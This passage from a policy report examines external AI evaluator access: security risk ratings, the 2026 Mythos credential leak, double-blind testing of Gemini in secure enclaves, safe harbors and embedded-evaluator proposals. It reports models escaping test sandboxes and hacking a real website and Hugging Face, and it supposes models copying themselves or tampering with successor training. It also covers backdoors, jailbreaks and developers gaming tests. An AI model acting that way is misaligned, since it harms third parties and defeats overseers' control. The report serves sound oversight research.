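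Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by training in a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The change affects everyone who uses that version afterwards. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, because the attacker only finds a way past its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues put jailbreaks in the same category as hidden instructions in emails or documents that the model reads.

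Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Credential compromise means someone steals or misuses an evaluator's password or access key. Access persistence means someone exploits an evaluator's access that still works after the project has ended.

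Hurel and colleagues treat weaponization, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven risks. They illustrate each risk with a real case, but most of the cases come from elsewhere in the industry, and the LLaMA case is the closest to an evaluation. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

### Sending queries and changing the model

Hurel and colleagues rate a risk high if the access is a main means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. They rate it medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings therefore don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The lowest-risk and highest-risk kinds of access to the model itself compare as follows.

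| Risk | Sending queries only | Changing the model's internals | Evidence cited for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | Experiments in copying models, a government note on distillation, a report on criminal chatbots |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable | An experiment in identifying models from their answers |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High | Experiments with backdoors and poisoned training data |
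| Jailbreak | High | High | Experiments |
| Weaponization | Medium | High | Experiments, a report on criminal chatbots |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | None |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | None |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | None |

Someone who can only send queries can't alter the model, so manipulation doesn't apply. The jailbreak rating is high because people jailbreak a model by sending it prompts. The theft rating is medium because of distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. Persistence matters because a long-lived account gives its user time to collect those answers.

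Someone who can change the model's internals can add a backdoor or train away its refusals for as long as the access lasts. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft from this access as only medium because they rate access to read the internals separately. They rate the theft risk of read access as high because it can include the weights.

The ratings for queries don't account for what an attacker can already do. Anyone with a customer account can try to jailbreak a released model, so giving the biology team an ordinary account adds almost nothing to that risk. The ratings matter more for an unreleased or unfiltered model that the public can't use.

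The ratings for changing the internals cover too much, from training on the evaluator's own examples to rewriting the weights directly. A team that fine-tunes through an API can work on a separate copy, which the developer can keep away from customers and delete afterwards, so a backdoor in that copy would never reach the public. The researchers who proposed the three access levels that the taskforce borrowed thought labs could already offer fine-tuning without serious security risks. The high rating for manipulation better fits someone who can alter the version the public uses, and a safety evaluator shouldn't need that access.

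The evidence is also thinner for the more alarming ratings. One study that Hurel and colleagues cite removed the safety training from an open Llama model by fine-tuning it, and another planted backdoors that survived later safety training. These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but the taskforce found no public case of an outside evaluator tampering with a lab's closed model. For accidental exposure, credentials and persistence, the ratings in both columns rest on the experts' judgment. Hurel and colleagues call all their ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and want data from real evaluations to replace them.

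### What went wrong in 2026

The first important case came in April, after the workshops. Anthropic had given a limited group of organizations a preview of its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no sign that its own systems were affected.

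This is credential compromise, one of the risks for which Hurel and colleagues cited no evidence in these ratings. It supports their view that stolen credentials make every other risk worse, however shallow the access. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A few more evaluators would have added little to that number, so the leak isn't an argument against evaluators in particular.

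In the other incidents, the models being tested acted outside the intended limits, a danger that the seven categories mostly leave out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that this had happened during cybersecurity tests at two outside testers, AISI and the company Irregular. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Irregular had meant to isolate them, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, and one model broke into a real website that it apparently took for part of the exercise. Meta reported a similar incident and attributed it to an independent tester's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

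Hurel and colleagues mention that a model might misbehave on its own, but they concentrate on what people do with access, whether deliberately or by mistake. Their matrix is about protecting the developer's model from outsiders. In these incidents, the model itself endangered strangers on the internet. An evaluator who gets a more capable model with fewer safeguards now has to guard against both what people do with access and what the model does on its own.

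### Who has to carry out the controls

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. For example, it can guard against theft by keeping the weights in a secure enclave and giving evaluators a workspace from which they can't export files. It can require hardware security keys to guard against stolen credentials, and it can also make access expire automatically.

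The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for nearly all the procedural and contractual controls. They screen staff, train them in security, keep and review logs of each session, and close accounts when someone leaves. Their contract can require the evaluator to pass a security assessment before it gets access, report any breach, tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours, and destroy data afterwards. In return, the developer can offer a safe harbor for good-faith research.

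This list has two problems. First, it has no separate entry for manipulation, one of the highest-rated risks of changing a model's internals. Testing fine-tuned models in isolation, which is listed under jailbreaks, would help with this. Second, some of the controls conflict with the evaluator's need for secrecy. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns in evaluators' queries to catch distillation, but a developer that can read the biology team's queries can also read its secret questions.

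### What this asks of a small team

Hurel and colleagues give no cost figures, but a university group or a five-person nonprofit could easily adopt some of these controls. Security keys are cheap, and a checklist for closing accounts takes a few hours to write. Contracts are harder, because a small group may have no lawyer who can negotiate with a lab. Clauses against competing with the developer could also be awkward for a university whose other departments build AI models. A university group would also have to screen new students every year.

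Monitoring is probably the largest expense. Agents can work through the night, and somebody has to be able to stop them. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, nearly all of a five-person nonprofit. Automatic alerts reduce that, but someone still has to build and answer them. Security also takes a larger share of a small group's staff time. If it takes two people's time, that is 40% of a staff of five and 4% of a staff of 50.

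Securing evaluations can take a lot of work, even for a well-funded organization like AISI. After the incident in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reconsidered its test designs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several AISI teams worked on this, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. On October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing, though it still had more work to do. A five-person nonprofit doesn't have several teams and can't expect that kind of help from a national agency.

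Free guidance helps a little. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, issue credentials that expire quickly, and practice emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent. It lists small businesses among its audiences but is mainly for senior leaders such as chief information security officers, whom a small nonprofit is unlikely to employ.

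A shared secure facility could spread most of these costs. It could hire one monitoring team for 20 evaluators, maintain one set of tested sandboxes, and pass one security assessment that every lab accepts. The evaluators would still pay for their own research, but they wouldn't each need a security department. The taskforce didn't consider this option, though it did call for the shared security standards such a facility would need.

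### One large target or many small ones

The main objection is that a facility serving many evaluators would be a more valuable target than any one of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that four labs each give access to five different evaluators, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. Each lab then has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one breach a year, so an average of 0.9 labs are affected annually. If all 20 evaluators instead work through one facility, with the same 5% chance of a breach that exposes all four labs, the average falls to 0.2 labs a year.

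But a breach of the facility could affect all four labs at once. The chance of all four being affected in the same year rises from about 0.3% (0.23⁴) to 5%. The facility might also be less safe than a single evaluator, because spies would try harder to get in. If its chance of a breach rose above 23%, sharing would also increase the average number of labs affected. The case for sharing therefore depends on whether the facility's better security outweighs the extra attacks it attracts.

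A breach at the data company Mercor illustrates the risk. Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026, attackers got in through a tampered version of an open-source library. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they may have taken information about how several labs train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The forum members who reached Mythos reportedly used details from this breach to find the model, so one breach can make the next easier. An evaluation facility would also run on open-source software and would have to check it carefully.

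Evaluators' secrets would be at risk too. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results. A thief who took every evaluator's hidden questions could sell them to developers, and the evaluators would have to write new ones. Losing the results might be more dangerous, because they can show which attacks work on which models.

Even if nothing is stolen, a mistake at a shared facility can affect several labs. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same testing environment had involved other labs' models. AISI's pause also shows that a country with only one facility might have nowhere to run its most dangerous tests while that facility fixes a fault.

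Some researchers would instead have evaluators work inside the lab. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators given access like an employee's there can see more under stronger security controls. This would spare a small team much of the expense and avoid creating a new target for attackers. But the lab would run the systems the evaluators use, and a team could work this way only if a lab invited it.

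A public facility would also be a less attractive target if it didn't hold any lab's weights. The labs would keep their models on their own servers, and the facility would supply secure workstations, sandboxes, monitoring staff and short-lived credentials. A thief who broke in would get a few hours of limited access instead of several complete models. The facility could store each evaluator's questions separately and encrypt them until a test begins, though the lab whose servers receive the questions could still see them. This arrangement seems safer than storing everything in one place, and it would still relieve small teams of most of the security work.

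## Double-blind evaluation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave could let the biology team test a model without exposing its secret questions to the developer or the developer's weights to the team. The model would answer the questions inside a machine whose operator can't read its contents. In August 2026 Google announced that two outside evaluators had tested one of its closed models this way.

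### What each side needs to hide

In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report on that trial, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has ever received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. Evaluators use the developer's API instead, and some hold back their best questions because they can't verify that the developer won't keep them. Bucknall and colleagues note that when OpenAI's o3 model took ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, the test's creators used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

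Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect an outside test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

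P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs things such as activations or a model without safeguards. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed rules, though it has no use for the questions themselves. A good solution has to reassure the developer without letting it watch every query.

One option is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data behind it. Bucknall and colleagues found auditing schemes that use such proofs to protect the model, but these schemes let its owner see the whole test. An enclave can protect both sides if they trust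 the companies that make the chips.

### How an enclave works

An enclave starts with a modified processor, such as one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, an impostor could forge signatures and the scheme would fail.

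Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer at the data center who read the memory directly would see only scrambled data.

Encryption is little help if the software inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer, so users need to know exactly which software is running. As each layer loads, from the firmware to the operating system to the application, the machine computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if even one line of the program changes. The chip signs the hashes in a statement called an attestation. Users send the chip a fresh random number to include in the statement, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The statement also contains a key for an encrypted connection, so users know they are sending their data to that enclave.

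A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. Reproducible builds solve this. The programmers publish their source code and arrange for everyone who compiles it to get exactly the same file. A user can then read the code, compile it and compare the file's hash with the enclave's. Users who lack the skill can rely on others to do it, because a single honest person who publishes a different hash exposes any fraud.

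The enclave also needs an operating system without remote login. Most operating systems let an administrator log in remotely, and an administrator who did so after the attestation could change the program.

Users still have to trust the lowest layer of Intel's and AMD's firmware, which nobody else can rebuild because the companies don't publish it. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave doesn't remove the need for trust, but that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read a user's data.

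### One secret question, step by step

The setup described so far protects one user from a cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two users from each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short program that takes both net worths, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the enclave's attestation and then sends in their net worth.

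This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an AI evaluation, the developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets the two sides submit and approve code that is partly hidden. If the biology team wanted to ask a closed model one secret question about a failed laboratory procedure, the process would have seven steps:

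1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The team prepares the question and any grading code, and the two sides confirm that they want to work together.
2. One side starts an enclave, for example at a cloud provider, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation of the software it is running.
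4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, the developer uploads a fake model that behaves like the real one but contains nothing secret. The team uses it to debug its code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. The developer uploads the real weights and code, and the team uploads the question and its own code. Either side can black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, along with the enclave's proof that the hidden parts contain only permitted operations. It then approves the computation or refuses.
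7. Once both approve, the enclave puts the question to the model and releases the result to whichever side they chose in advance.

The developer blacks out parts of its code to hide which operations it uses and in what order. The individual operations are too basic to be secret. The code for a language model mostly adds and multiplies large arrays of numbers, using public libraries such as PyTorch. A companion tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against a list of permitted operations, which can include adding two arrays but not opening a network connection. The team doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but it knows that the code can't send the team's question out of the enclave.

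The developer needs a stricter list for the team's hidden code because, even without network access, grading code could copy some of the weights into the result the team receives. Trask and colleagues therefore also exclude operations that would leak the model. That list may be hard to write when the team wants to study activations, since they are part of what the developer is protecting.

Under this procedure, the developer approves in advance what the team's code can do, so it knows the team is staying within those limits even though it can't see the queries.

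### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using stand-ins for the secret model and test. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

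The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing the evaluation and agreeing to run it, even though there were only five questions and nothing was really secret. Participants complained about too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

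The rehearsal wasn't fully double-blind. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which companies usually keep secret. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that Anthropic could see AISI's evaluation code, though not the questions. Hiding parts of the code is meant to address both problems.

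Beers and Toner, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an early funder of PySyft, concluded that scaling to the largest models would take a lot of engineering but that the basic research was done. That seems a little too confident, because OpenMined's own list of future work included an open research problem. GPUs in a large cluster constantly exchange messages, and the timing of those messages might reveal something about the model even if the contents are encrypted.

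### The 2026 trial on Gemini

The 2026 trial used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it had described as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier models. Miles Brundage launched it in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

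AVERI used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which tests whether chatbots resist harmful requests. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

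The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights into it over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses in either of the two evaluations, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

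The partners published no safety scores. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The trial showed that the method can work with real secrets, but the public learned nothing about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That is acceptable for a first trial on a small model that was already a year old. The enclave controls who receives the result but not what they can say about it, so if a later test is supposed to inform the public, the two sides should agree beforehand on what the evaluator may publish.

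### Google as owner, host and verifier

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of the design. Rewriting Gemini to use only operations from public libraries would have been too much work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI couldn't inspect and the tool couldn't check against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, although it therefore couldn't be sure from the code alone that its prompts would stay inside the enclave.

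The enclave's operating system, Google's Confidential Space, wasn't fully reproducible either. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it couldn't confirm for itself that this version matched the public source code.

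Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. In the full design, each side independently checks the chip manufacturer's signature.

This matters more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider couldn't read a customer's data without the chip manufacturer's help, and that the two have little reason to collude. Here, the cloud provider was also the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. An enclave should still protect the questions, but only if someone other than the cloud provider checks the attestation. Since Google checked its own, a dishonest Google could in principle have vouched for software that differed from what AVERI had approved, and might not have needed Intel's help.

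Google also had physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues mention in their account of the 2024 trial that researchers have broken earlier secure hardware by inducing faults or observing side effects of its computations. Manufacturers have improved their chips in response, but a company that owns the building has more opportunity to try new attacks.

Google DeepMind's announcement of the trial, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is probably true, but the evidence for it depends partly on Google's honesty. There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little to gain from cheating because nobody planned to publish the scores.

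The trial's safeguards work well against accidents, such as a server logging prompts that later end up in training data. Accidental contamination is common, so this protection is already useful. The safeguards are weaker against a developer that deliberately cheats. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to be especially important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, whose questions may be classified. Those evaluators would have good reason to ask for more protection than AVERI had.

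Some of this is easy to improve. AVERI could check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself, and someone other than Google could run the machine. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, because Microsoft hosted the enclave on a cloud that neither Anthropic nor AISI owned. A publicly owned computer could also be a neutral host. Google might hesitate to send its weights there, although the enclave is supposed to protect them from whoever runs the machine.

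### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA and didn't measure it in the trial. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides better evidence. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

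With well-configured software, the enclave's protection made models about 1% to 3% slower at generating text. With standard software, or with long prompts and short answers, the slowdown could reach 30% to 40%. Nearly all of the delay comes from communication, and the arithmetic is hardly affected. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small instructions, and encryption raises the time for each one from about 3.5 microseconds to nearly 16. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions for each step, a step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one package, a step took 4% longer.

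A machine with several GPUs also has to encrypt the traffic between them. Running one large model was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, because it involves much more of this traffic. That slowdown is still small enough for an evaluator to fine-tune a model inside an enclave to look for hidden abilities.

A 40% loss of speed would raise the cost of the same evaluation by two-thirds. A small team would therefore need someone who knows how to configure the software, or a shared facility that had already configured it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the cost looks low, but their paired comparisons are careful and they report the bad results. They didn't test whether the protection is secure, how long an enclave takes to start, or how several machines perform together.

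Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, so it would need at least 13 GPUs like the one in the Gemini trial. Trask and colleagues plan to move to clusters of machines with encrypted connections. Newer hardware may make this less urgent for some models, since the eight B200s in Asad and Grunseid's machine together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion weights. A model several times larger would still need a cluster, which would require answering the question about the timing of messages.

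### What secrecy doesn't solve

An attestation identifies the software that ran, but it doesn't show that the developer uploaded the same model it sells. The developer knows when a double-blind test is happening, so it could supply a better-behaved version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. The enclave could compute a hash of the weights as the identifier, but the developer would also have to prove that the public product uses weights with the same hash. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models as a future feature.

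EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, faced a similar problem in a trial with OpenMined that used PySyft to examine training data instead of a model. Such checks could help the biology team, because a model's low score on questions about pathogens is easier to believe when its training data contains almost nothing on the subject.

EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, including a private set from AISI. The outside evaluator searched them for three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using fake data. EleutherAI then reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, and released only a summary.

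| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of flagged documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

The search showed that the data contained all three subjects, which was its purpose. It would be less reliable for showing that a subject was absent, because it missed about 40% of the relevant documents on the two viruses, and the evaluator couldn't read the documents to find out why. The setup kept EleutherAI's data secret but not the evaluator's code, which EleutherAI could read. The evaluator also had no proof that the search had run as written on the promised data. EleutherAI says future versions need to fix this.

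Double-blind testing also doesn't give evaluators deeper access. AVERI saw only Gemini's answers, much as a customer would. An enclave could allow more. Tinfoil, a company that provides enclaves, and Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, propose a system that would let an auditor record and change a model's activations inside the enclave, while controls limit and monitor what data leaves (Tinfoil, 2026).

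Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain dangerous models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. This would be welcome after the escapes of 2026, but it may not work, because in their account of attestation the machine computes each hash as the software loads. They warn that someone who logs in afterwards could change the code without the users knowing. A model's changes during a test might go unnoticed in the same way, unless the enclave kept computing hashes while it ran.

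Hiding a test from the developer also has a drawback. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Their preference seems right for tests that check a developer's claims, but working together openly may be better when the aim is to find and repair as many faults as possible.

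Because outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body that would inspect evaluators and approve those that meet a standard. They also suggest keeping tests secret only where the subject requires it.

### Who pays for it now

Philanthropy pays for much of this work. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helped take its evaluation software from early prototypes to the Gemini trial. OpenMined's earlier funders include Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta. It also asks for donations from people who believe that secure, independent evaluation "should exist as public infrastructure".

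AVERI took no payment for testing Gemini, according to MINT Research. AVERI refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts API credits from several labs, including Google DeepMind. Trask and colleagues don't report what the trial cost. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, so much of the cost was probably lawyers' and engineers' time, which Google can afford more easily than a university can.

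Governments have mostly contributed staff and test questions, through AISI in 2024 and Singapore's institute in 2026. The US government joined in March 2026, when CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) that the two will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards.

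The announcement mentions no money. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to an agreement of this kind, but it can't pay its partner. The announcement's only examples of AI's effects concern the workforce and productivity, although it lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality. The agreement could still help small evaluators if it produces standard contracts and a standard way to review code, because they wouldn't have to negotiate every test from scratch. But it doesn't pay for an enclave they could use or require any developer to put a model in one.

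## Access granted on the companies' terms

Outside evaluators usually test a closed model with its developer's permission. This arrangement needs no public facility, and it sometimes gives evaluators more access than a facility could. But the developer decides who can test the model, what they see and how much they may publish.

### Ordinary accounts and safe harbors

The biology team can open an ordinary account, but its questions about pathogens may break the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. It found that terms meant to stop misuse also discouraged safety research, because a company could suspend a researcher's account with little explanation or chance of appeal. Midjourney had banned an artist who was documenting how closely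 its image generator reproduced copyrighted film images.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two protections. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security holes. A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts from being suspended for such work. They suggested that an independent body, such as NAIRR, could vet researchers on the companies' behalf to distinguish them from attackers. They also wanted companies to explain suspensions and hear appeals. Vetting would cost a public institution little, because it requires no supercomputer or model weights.

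Few companies or governments have adopted these protections. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around a model's technical protections to study bias and similar harms. It reasoned that the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which copyright law doesn't govern. Account protection is therefore more important than legal protection, but companies have done less to provide it.

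Even with both protections, the team would still have only black-box access.

### Researcher programs and the access gap

Some labs also give researchers free use of their models. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits and reviewed applications every three months. Anthropic had a similar program for safety and alignment research. At $2 a run, $1,000 pays for 500 agent runs, which is enough for a student project but less than half of the 1,200 in the hacking study priced earlier. The credits mostly pay for access that any customer can buy, so they do little to narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders can study.

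A lab's staff can work with a new model long before the public can, and some models never reach the public in the same form. Anthropic, for example, first offered Mythos only to selected organizations. Outside researchers therefore study behavior that insiders may have seen months earlier, and they can't check what a lab says about its newest model. They also have weaker AI tools for their own research.

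Evaluators who wait for a model's public release can also miss earlier dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. A misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training.

Some of this gap is justified. Limiting a dangerous model to a few organizations gives them time to fix the security flaws it finds, and academics can still develop many methods on open-weight models.

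Favored evaluators already get more access than academics do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could use a "railfree" version and read the model's unedited written reasoning. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

### The offers of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident. In September, five company leaders said they supported embedding outside evaluators in AI labs: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Elon Musk. Altman promised "employee-like access" on September 12.

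Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage of AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in an enclave. They set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier labs don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
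2. **Different viewpoints.** Each lab embeds several organizations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
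4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators don't face lawsuits or lose their funding because they reached an unflattering conclusion.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one on one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a lab to meet alone. A lab can promise not to sue, but evaluators can't be confident of their funding if it comes from the company they might criticize.

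On September 22, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle would give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company ignored a warning, because publishing that would put nobody at risk.

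### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff before it had signed the new agreements. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

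OpenAI said an investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not made the details public.

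In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they stepped outside their jobs when they dealt with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.

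Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. According to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive email.

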